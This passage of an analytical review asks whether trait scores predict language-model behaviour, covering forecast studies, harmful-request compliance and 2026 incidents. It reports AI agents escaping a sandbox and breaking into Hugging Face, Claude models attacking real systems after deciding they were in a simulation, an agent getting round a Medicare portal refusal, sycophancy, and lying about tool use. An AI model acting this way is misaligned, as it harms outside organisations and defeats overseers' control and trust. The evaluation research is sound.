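The clusters also allow a simpler explanation of the negative result for implicit bias, which Kocielnik and colleagues compare to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. Suppose a model sorts 90% of the words along stereotyped lines whatever the questionnaire was about, and rates its intention to be unbiased at 6.5 and its intention to sort quickly and intuitively at 3. Its behaviour then fits the unbiased intention 10% of the time and the intuitive one 90%. The higher rating goes with the worse fit, so the correlation is strongly negative even though the behaviour never changed.

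The measured behaviour was close to this, since it changed far less between the two policies than the self-reports did. When the researchers compared raw bias scores between matched pairs of runs, a stronger stated intention to be unbiased was associated with only slightly more bias (a correlation of 0.16). The −0.59 is therefore good evidence that the models' stated intentions misdescribe their behaviour, but weak evidence that stronger intentions make the bias worse.

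In the same comparison of matched pairs, the relation disappeared for sycophancy (−0.02) but became stronger for the card game (0.46). Within each cluster of card game runs, those with higher stated intentions also tended to fit the policy better. So although the card game gave the weakest of the three positive results in the table, it may be the best evidence that self-reports vary with the degree of the behaviour, at least within one conversation.

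Honesty is harder to judge because its two policies, reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites. The surviving correlation of 0.53 also comes mainly from three models, with values of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. The averaging method stretches values near 1, which gives these three more weight, and the plain average is about 0.34. For most of the models, the relation for honesty was weak or absent across sessions too. The task measures only whether a model's confidence is accurate and consistent, which is a small part of what people usually mean by honesty.

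### Was the comparison fair to the Big Five?

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the best Big Five trait for each of the first three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 relations between a trait and a task in individual models, three were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the three was in the expected direction.

However, the Big Five scores had almost no reproducible variation. The specific questions covered two contrasting policies, which changed both the answers and the behaviour. The Big Five items were the same every time, so a given model's scores could differ only because of its sampling settings and system prompt. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in another session with the same settings, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.01 (openness) to 0.10 (neuroticism). With reliabilities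 this low, measurement error would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 with a perfectly recorded behaviour to 0.16 for neuroticism and 0.05 for openness.

Kocielnik and colleagues reply that the scales are reliable because answers to different items on the same trait agree, but this agreement doesn't mean the scores are stable from one session to the next.

The researchers ran a fairer test by giving each model 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. With these personas, openness scores correlated 0.61 between sessions. But within the same session, their correlations with risk-taking, honesty and implicit bias ranged only from −0.08 to 0.21, where positive values are in the expected direction. Unreliable scores therefore explain little of this weak relationship, at least for openness.

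Personas didn't make the specific questions reliable predictors of behaviour either. In separate sessions, the correlation for sycophancy reached only 0.09, the one for honesty fell to 0.38, and no model gained a clearly positive relation between its answers and its behaviour. A persona can therefore give a model a distinctive and stable questionnaire profile without making its behaviour correspondingly distinctive.

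These results do not settle whether models with higher trait scores behave differently from other models, which is the comparison the ape studies suggest. Models with higher average neuroticism did turn over fewer cards, as the human findings would suggest (standardised coefficient 0.63, 95% interval 0.21 to 1.05). But models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The estimate for the relation between conscientiousness and honesty was 0.68, with an interval that included zero (−0.26 to 1.63). With eight such relations and 11 models, the Big Five have hardly been tested as predictors of differences between models.

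### Reference letters and police scenarios

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in tasks closer to ordinary use. The sexism test includes the claim that women seek power by getting control over men, and the matching task was to write reference letters, for example for a 20-year-old student called Kelly. Kocielnik and colleagues summarise the result as "weak-to-negative ecological validity", meaning that the test scores had little relation to behaviour in the tasks, or a negative one.

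Safety training may be part of the reason. A model that has learned to reject offensive statements will probably disagree with the claim about women no matter how it writes its letters. If every model disagrees firmly, the scores barely differ, which leaves little variation to correlate with the letters.

A questionnaire can measure traits without asking for self-descriptions. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used situational judgement tests, which present a realistic problem and several defensible responses. Each scenario came from police work and had six options, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five broad traits similar to the Big Five. A language model playing a police officer might choose to review procedure (conscientiousness) or to calm a distressed person (agreeableness). Its trait scores came from its choices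 over many scenarios.

Agreeableness measured with scenarios correlated 0.70 with results on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for self-reported agreeableness. Scenario scores correlated more strongly than self-reports for nearly all the traits. This fits the finding that specific questions work better than general ones, and makes scenarios a promising replacement for self-report.

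Yost and colleagues worked mainly with one small model, Gemma-3-4b, and many invented officers of eight types. The gap between 0.70 and 0.51 would be hard to explain by chance if the correlations were calculated across hundreds of individual officers. But neither correlation would be significant if they were calculated across the eight types, since the threshold would then be 0.71.

One extreme type could also strongly influence the results, as the injured male Pax did at Gombe. The "Avoider", a disengaged officer, scored about five standard deviations below the baseline on both EmoBench and honesty-humility.

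The scenario test and EmoBench also have similar formats. In both, the model reads about a situation and picks an option, so a tendency to pick the kindest-sounding option would raise both scores. The names of the traits can mislead too. Honesty-humility is about sincerity and fairness, which differ from factual accuracy, and it correlated negatively with scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Choosing the model with the highest honesty-humility score would therefore have been a poor way to find a truthful one.

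Finally, the prompts for both tests included the same character description. If the description is of a warm officer, the model can play a warm officer both times, and the scores will correlate even if the model has no lasting tendency of its own. Researchers could rule this out by comparing different models without personas, but they would need far more than 11 models.

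## Language models: forecasts from simulated deployment checked against real use

The questionnaire studies checked one test against another. In 2026, OpenAI published forecasts of how often its models would misbehave and compared them with what the models did in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, which is close for behaviours that often occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. But for the newest model in the study, assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous one was about as accurate. The forecasts don't use trait scores, so they matter here mainly as a standard that a trait score would have to beat.

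### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied it to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they did the following:

1. They sampled past conversations with GPT-5.2 from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details.
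2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removed GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it.
3. GPT-5.4 wrote a new reply.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the reply for each undesired behaviour. The share of replies showing a behaviour became the forecast.
5. After GPT-5.4's release, the same graders measured the same rates in its real conversations.

The 20 behaviours include harassment, help with violent crime, lying about what a tool returned and falsely claiming to have finished work. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each earlier model.

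Because real users wrote the messages, little in them suggests a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all conversations from standard test sets.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The published figures for GPT-5.4 come from the April forecasts. The team registered these after the conversations had taken place, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

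### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behaviour is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. With an error factor of 15, the forecast for the same behaviour would be either 150 or 0.67 in 100,000, and a developer who saw the lower figure would probably give the behaviour low priority.

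The table shows six of the behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies. The simulated rate was closer than GPT-5.2's rate to the rate in real use for the first three behaviours, and further from it for the other three.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
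| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates correlated 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's predictions correlate 0.88 with the real rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate 0.87 with them.

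Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the old rates on a measure of how probable each forecast made the observed counts. On that measure, the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The median error factors, calculated from the same rates, are 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the old rates.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer than the old rate for eight of these, but for only three of the other nine. By definition, the old rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for the 11, and nobody knows before release which behaviours they will be. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, and repeating the old rate can never predict one.

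### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covering nine of the behaviours, all involving disallowed content. Across three releases, 13 of the real rates for these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right about eight and the difficult prompts about nine, both close to guessing.

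Failure rates on difficult prompts are also hard to convert into rates in real use, because such prompts deliberately over-represent problem cases. GPT-5.4 never failed on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the team's conversion formula, fitted to earlier models, gave a rate of 0.7 in 100,000. The simulation gave 12.0 in 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4.

The simulation's rate estimates were better for six of the nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as a confirmed prediction because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts were not significantly better than estimates based on either the difficult prompts (p = 0.13) or the old rates (p = 0.64).

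### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this *calculator hacking*, and it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. An automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release, even though the team had built the simulation from conversations with an earlier model. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the search in retrospect.

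The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again using its own real conversations. If a change in what users asked had caused the error, this should have removed it. Most of the error remained, so the simulated environment was probably the cause. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5.

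Tools will remain difficult to simulate, because the result of a search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model supplied the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator had the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. The paper also forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour in this setting but gives no later rates to check those forecasts against.

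### When the forecaster also marks the result

The same graders score replies before and after release, so an error they make both times will not show up as a forecasting error. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies contain a certain kind of lie, both before and after release, and the grader misses half of them. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 5 in 100,000, and the forecast will look perfect. Similarly, keepers who share a belief about large males can agree in their ratings even if the belief is wrong.

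Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes looking at how users respond to a model to find its failures. Users' complaints would help because they are evidence about the outcome that doesn't depend on the original graders, although users can't complain about a lie they haven't noticed.

OpenAI also chose the behaviours, built the graders and holds the data. The study excludes OpenAI's business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the rates there could be quite different. To its credit, the team registered its forecasts publicly and disclosed mistakes that had made its method look better. For example, it had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

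The forecasts also assume that people will keep using ChatGPT in similar ways. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour between one and three weeks after release, which left users little time to change their habits. For many behaviours, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, including severe ones.

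### A check with public conversations

Outsiders can run a version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* When they ranked the models by how often each behaviour occurred, the WildChat ranking correlated 0.57 on average with the ranking from real use. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate in the WildChat simulation and in real use.

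The predicted rates were less accurate. Williams and colleagues found an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Errors were far larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are uncommon in the old conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also work for OpenAI, and no independent replication appears to have been published. An outside group could generate and grade the replies, but it would need the developer's real rates to check its forecasts.

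Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a set of invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two tests' rankings of these eleven correlated at 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may reflect a general level of safety and quality, which would be the kind of broad difference a trait score is supposed to capture. But the rankings would also agree if newer models simply did better on everything, without any more specific disposition. The other developers' models had no rates from real use to compare against, so the correlation shows that the two tests agree but doesn't show that either forecast real behaviour.

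### Signs and samples

Deployment Simulation makes a model produce the behaviour in question and counts how often that happens, rather than measuring a trait. The equivalent for apes would be to forecast a male's fights next month by counting his fights this month, without asking a keeper how aggressive he is.

Psychologists call this the difference between signs and samples. A *sign* is a score thought to reflect a disposition that influences the outcome, while a *sample* is a piece of the outcome behaviour itself. Wernimont and Campbell argued in 1968 that samples predict better, as *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* recounts. A 1965 review had already found little evidence that personality tests predicted how well people would do at work, according to *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*.

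Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018), in *Admission testing for higher education*, studied a university admission test that uses a sample of the coursework. Applicants to a Dutch psychology degree read two chapters of a first-year textbook and took an exam on them. In one year's intake, the scores correlated 0.49 with first-year grades. The test predicts grades because it closely resembles what students later have to do. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement* concludes that "when you can reliably sample the criterion behaviour, we do not need traits".

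Samples are less useful for explaining why the behaviour happens. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to a score that predicts very different things, and a simulated rate of lying about tools predicts only the real rate of lying about tools. The GPT-5.4 results also give some reason to doubt that honesty is a single trait. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, lying about tools tripled, concealing uncertainty hardly changed, and false claims to be working in the background fell by about half. One honesty score could not have predicted all of these changes, but they come from only one new release, and a broad trait might still distinguish models from different developers.

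### What a trait score would have to add

*Incremental validity* is what a score adds to a prediction once cheaper or more obvious predictors are included. A common measure is

ΔR² = R²(existing predictors and new score) − R²(existing predictors)

where R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for. Niessen and colleagues found that their admission test had incremental validity over high school grades, for instance.

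Williams and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in GPT-5.4's real rates the simulation explains, but an ordinary regression on their published rates gives a rough estimate. Across the 20 behaviours, on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5.2's real rates account for about 76% of the variation in GPT-5.4's. Adding the simulated rates raises this to about 80%, so ΔR² is 0.04. Without calculator hacking, the worst miss, adding them would raise the share from 78% to 90%. Dropping a behaviour after seeing the results isn't a fair way to judge a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on this one.

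A trait score would have to improve on a prediction that already uses both the old rate and the simulated rate. No published study appears to have tested this. Yost and colleagues may have come closest with their scenario tests, but they compared the trait scores with benchmark results rather than with behaviour in real use.

As with the questionnaires, the test would need many models, about 85 to reliably detect a correlation of 0.30. Grading more behaviours wouldn't reduce that number, because a model has the same agreeableness score whether the outcome is harassment or fabricated facts. OpenAI's study checked its forecasts against real use for only three models.

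Trait scores are most likely to be useful when there are no suitable past conversations to sample. A company with a new product has none to replay, and conversations from older products may reveal little about how a model will behave with tools it has never had before. If an honesty score from ordinary chats predicted which models would lie about those tools, it would provide information that replaying the chats might miss. To test this, researchers would have to record the scores before the tools were in use and then compare them with the models' actual rates of lying.

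## Compliance with harmful requests as an outcome for trait scores

OpenAI could check its forecasts against real use because it has records of its users' conversations. Most researchers don't, so when they want an outcome that matters for safety, they often measure how many harmful requests a model complies with. Several studies have found that this compliance rate changes when researchers train or prompt a model to show a trait. Another found moderate correlations between the values 28 models favoured and their scores on a test of harmful behaviour. But none of these studies measured the outcome after the model had been in use for a while, and one took both the trait score and the outcome from the same kind of answers.

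### How researchers obtain a compliance rate

A compliance rate requires a fixed list of harmful requests, at least one reply to each, and a grader, usually another language model, to classify whether each reply carries out the request. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a test with 313 StrongREJECT requests, graded by GPT-4o. The models always chose the most probable next word, which gives one fixed reply per request. Researchers can instead sample ten replies with some randomness. A model that complies in one of the ten then scores 10% on that request, whereas the fixed reply would probably have scored 0%.

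Compliance is a popular outcome because it can be collected quickly and in large numbers. The orang-utan study recorded 25 deaths in seven years, whereas anyone with access to a model can collect 313 replies to harmful requests in an afternoon. If the model complies with 10% of the requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 13%, which is precise enough to distinguish many models.

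That interval accounts only for chance in which requests are on the list. It doesn't account for grading errors or the possibility that a model behaves differently on another list. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second problem. Its researchers wrote new scenarios from descriptions of those in existing behaviour tests. Models' behaviour in the new scenarios predicted their results on the original tests less well than their answers to abstract questions did, and those answers were themselves poor predictors.

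### Changing a trait and measuring what follows

Some researchers change a trait and see whether the model behaves differently. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. To lower conscientiousness, they told a model to respond like someone described by ten adjectives, including extremely irresponsible, lazy and careless. GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick then scored 20 to 40 percentage points lower on safety tests.

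Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions about ethics, common misconceptions or hazardous knowledge, and none measures compliance with harmful requests. The models also did substantially worse on a test of general knowledge, so a model playing someone lazy may have got more questions wrong in general, including those about ethics.

Another of their prompts is harder to explain this way. It combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, and lowered scores for everyday moral judgement by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B. General knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. This shows that a model can play an unpleasant character without losing much knowledge, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves when nobody asks it to play one.

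Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, measured compliance directly. They trained a separate version of each of eight open-weight models for each of 15 values, rewarding replies that expressed the value, and then prompted each version to express its value. When given 500 harmful instructions, versions trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the original models, while those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Creativity reduced refusals the most, even though being creative doesn't imply being willing to help with a crime.

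In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models to disagree with just 66 unpleasant self-descriptions from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and used no harmful requests in training. During training, an algorithm altered the model's internal activations to push it towards agreeing, so the model had to learn to disagree anyway. Qwen3-8B then carried out almost none of the requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safeguards, carried out 33% of plain requests, down from 79%.

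A model could also reach a low compliance rate by refusing nearly everything. To check this, Merzouk and colleagues used 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them before the training and 66% afterwards. This increase is a real drawback, but a version trained directly to refuse harmful requests refused 99% of the harmless prompts.

The control experiments raise a bigger problem for the idea that the trait itself lowers compliance. One reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with "I insult people" and disagree with "I love to help others". Others shuffled the answers or used traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All of these versions could also reach compliance rates of 5% or less, though they lost much more general ability. If agreeableness reduced compliance, training for the opposite should have increased it. The content of the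 statements evidently matters for preserving ability, but much of the fall in compliance may come from this kind of training, whatever the trait.

A neutral control can expose such side effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* describes a version of each model trained to speak as a person without any of the beliefs under study. In two of the three models, this version was 33 and 23 percentage points less likely than the untrained model to suggest that distressed users seek help. Without the neutral version, researchers could easily have attributed the change to a belief.

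### Predicting from the traits a model already has

The ape studies tested whether existing personality differences between animals predicted what happened to them, without changing any animal's personality. A model's buyer has a similar question about existing models.

Models' direct descriptions of their own behaviour are a poor guide to what they do. *Strangers to Themselves* found an average correlation of only 0.04 between the two, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models had to choose between two situations.

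Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, instead used a model's choices to rate it on 16 values. Their method, LitmusValues, gives the model 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Each option represents one or more values, such as Truthfulness or Care. When the model picks an option, that option's values gain rating points from the other option's values, much as a male at Gombe gained points when a rival pant-grunted to him.

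The researchers compared these ratings with published HarmBench scores for 28 models. A higher HarmBench score here means safer behaviour. Six of the 16 rank correlations were significant.

| Value | Correlation with HarmBench safety score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

With 28 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction for 16 values, the threshold is about 0.54, and only Sustainability passes. Six of the 16 correlations are significant without the correction, whereas chance alone would produce about one. But the six are not independent, because one value can gain points only when another loses them. Care may have a negative correlation partly because models that favour Privacy have to rank something else lower.

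The directions also make some sense. Within the dilemmas, options that expressed Truthfulness were less likely to involve seeking power or violating privacy, while options that expressed Care were more likely to involve deception. HarmBench covers misuse that the dilemmas do not, such as cybercrime and biological weapons, so the ratings are related to a rather different kind of behaviour, which is what Cronbach and Meehl wanted from a test. This is stronger evidence that trait-like scores can distinguish existing models than the prompting studies provide.

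### When the score and the outcome mean the same thing

A harmlessness score that counts refusals will predict compliance almost perfectly, because the compliance rate is nearly 100% minus the refusal rate. Two scores can overlap like this even when they have different names.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that their value scores identify the safer of two models 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this predictive validity, but they took both the prompts and the safety scores from the same safety test, SALAD-Bench. Another model inferred values such as social responsibility and rule-following from the replies. If a model refuses a harmful prompt and explains that the act would hurt people, its social responsibility score can rise. Refusing the same kind of prompt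 also raises its safety score.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) describes an earlier version of this design, with 17 models and 100 prompts from the same source. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites this line of work as accurately predicting safety from values. More accurately, it shows that two readings of a model's answers to harmful prompts agree.

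Ye and colleagues could use data they already have to reduce the overlap. They also measured values from ordinary psychological prompts, and within each model these scores correlated 0.87 on average with those from harmful prompts. If the scores from ordinary prompts alone still identified the safer model, the result would be much more informative.

Training can create the same overlap. Arora and colleagues took some of their examples from safety training datasets, where a reply that mentions the law is probably often a refusal, so their legality training may have taught refusal directly. Merzouk and colleagues describe their statements as unrelated to harm, but disagreeing with one of them, "I take advantage of others", is fairly close to rejecting harm.

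Agreeableness is ambiguous in another way. An agreeable model might refuse to help with a crime because it would hurt the victim, or help because the user wants it to. Researchers would have to choose between these predictions before testing the model.

### How mixed groups create a correlation

Suppose researchers compare ten ordinary models with ten whose safety training has been removed, and that removing it also lowers agreeableness scores by one point. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.5 points for agreeableness and 5 percentage points for the rate of compliance with harmful requests, and the two measures are unrelated.

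| Models | Average agreeableness | Average compliance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary models | 5.5 | 5% | 0 |
| Ten without safety training | 4.5 | 90% | 0 |
| All twenty | 5.0 | 47.5% | −0.70 |

A correlation of −0.70 across 20 models is highly significant, but it shows only that removing safety training changed both agreeableness scores and compliance with harmful requests. The agreeableness scores would not help someone choose among the ten ordinary models. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each trained model with its original version.

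Models can also group by developer, because each developer has its own training methods, and this may affect the LitmusValues results. In the published table, the correlation between Privacy and HarmBench is about −0.2 among seven OpenAI models and 0.1 among five Gemini models, compared with 0.51 overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a higher Privacy rating than Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but a lower safety score than either. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate relation within developers, but the overall correlation may mostly reflect differences between them.

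### Turning compliance into a later outcome

Chiu and colleagues present their ratings as a possible early warning system, but their study tested concurrent validity because the HarmBench scores were already public. Rerunning HarmBench on the same models a month later wouldn't change that.

Misuse after release does depend on later events:

successful misuse = harmful requests × share the model carries out

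A benchmark gives every model the same requests, just as the macaque researchers gave every animal the same dose of virus. This makes models easy to compare, but real misusers choose which model to ask and change their requests when one refuses. Suppose models A and B each receive 10,000 harmful requests a month. A carries out 2% of them (200) and B carries out 10% (1,000). If half of A's misusers switch to B, A's total falls to 100 and B's rises to 1,500, although neither model has changed. If those who stay with A learn to word their requests differently, A's compliance rate will change too.

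A later outcome would have to come from real conversations. Researchers would record a model's trait scores before its release, then take a random sample of conversations some months afterwards and count the harmful requests and how many of them the model carried out. A developer's count of banned accounts wouldn't be enough by itself, since it could also rise if detection improved or the number of users grew.

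OpenAI's deployment study measured something close to this outcome: how often its models helped with violent wrongdoing. But its rates are shares of all replies, so they depend on both how often people asked for such help and how often the models gave it when asked. To test the models' traits, researchers would need separate figures for each.

The trait score would also have to improve on a forecast based on the model's compliance rate before release. Creativity would be a good trait to test because researchers could score it from harmless writing tasks, which would avoid most of the overlap in meaning between the trait and the outcome. If more creative models later complied with more harmful requests than less creative models with the same pre-release compliance rate, the creativity score would improve the forecast.

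## Deployment incidents as an outcome for trait scores

A deployment incident is a recorded event in which a model caused harm or acted without authorisation, either in use or under test with access to real systems. Researchers can produce a compliance rate whenever they like, but deployment incidents are more like the deaths in the ape studies, because they matter in themselves and their records don't come from whoever gave the trait score.

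There were many deployment incidents in 2026, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether trait scores recorded beforehand predicted them. Such a test would be difficult to run on the public records because they rarely include the number of runs without an incident, several incidents may share one cause, and developers sometimes hold back the models they worry about most.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

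On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
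| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |

The expert testers were the closest equivalent to the apes' keepers, since they had spent time with the model and formed a general impression of it. OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trial over the testers' impressions.

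That is weak evidence that testers' impressions predict incidents, though it may be fair criticism of the decision. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't describe how testers felt about the others. If some testers feel uneasy about four updates in five, there would have been an 80% chance of unease before the bad one even if unease were unrelated to incidents. Even if the withdrawn update had been the only one of the five that made testers uneasy, they would have had a one in five chance of picking it by luck.

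People also remember the doubts that came true, as they remember the ratings of Passion, the Gombe chimpanzee who later killed infants. "Slightly off" could have described many failures, and if the update had turned out to be rude, the remark would now look like a warning about rudeness. A proper forecast would have required recording a sycophancy score for every update before its release.

The user trial had a different problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. People often like being flattered, so sycophancy could improve the model's results. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The full release exposed far more people to the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

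### What developers had measured before the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

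These were early samples of the behaviour itself rather than trait scores. OpenAI came closer to a trait score after the incident. It searched its training records and found that agents had probed their environment increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure.

However, OpenAI had used "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve the monitor it used for this search. This is criterion contamination, as at Gombe. A monitor tuned to this intrusion will find precursors of the intrusion in the model that carried it out. OpenAI could test the monitor fairly by leaving it unchanged and applying it to new models before anyone knows how they will behave.

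The new test also suggests that circumstances matter a great deal. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Task difficulty seems to have mattered too. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A score from easy tasks in ordinary ChatGPT might therefore have been a poor guide to what happened in July.

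On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped its attack.

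Comparing this order with the models' scores for caution would be a weak test of those scores, because each model had a different exercise, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Even if caution scores had no relation to behaviour, three models would fall into the predicted order one time in six. In its account, Anthropic also doesn't compare what the models did with any earlier trait score. It mentions earlier tests of hacking ability, but those don't measure a model's willingness to stop.

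The third case happened on 18 June but became public only in September. An OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines when an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused it access to some information, and the agent got round the refusal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. No earlier trait score for the model appears to be public.

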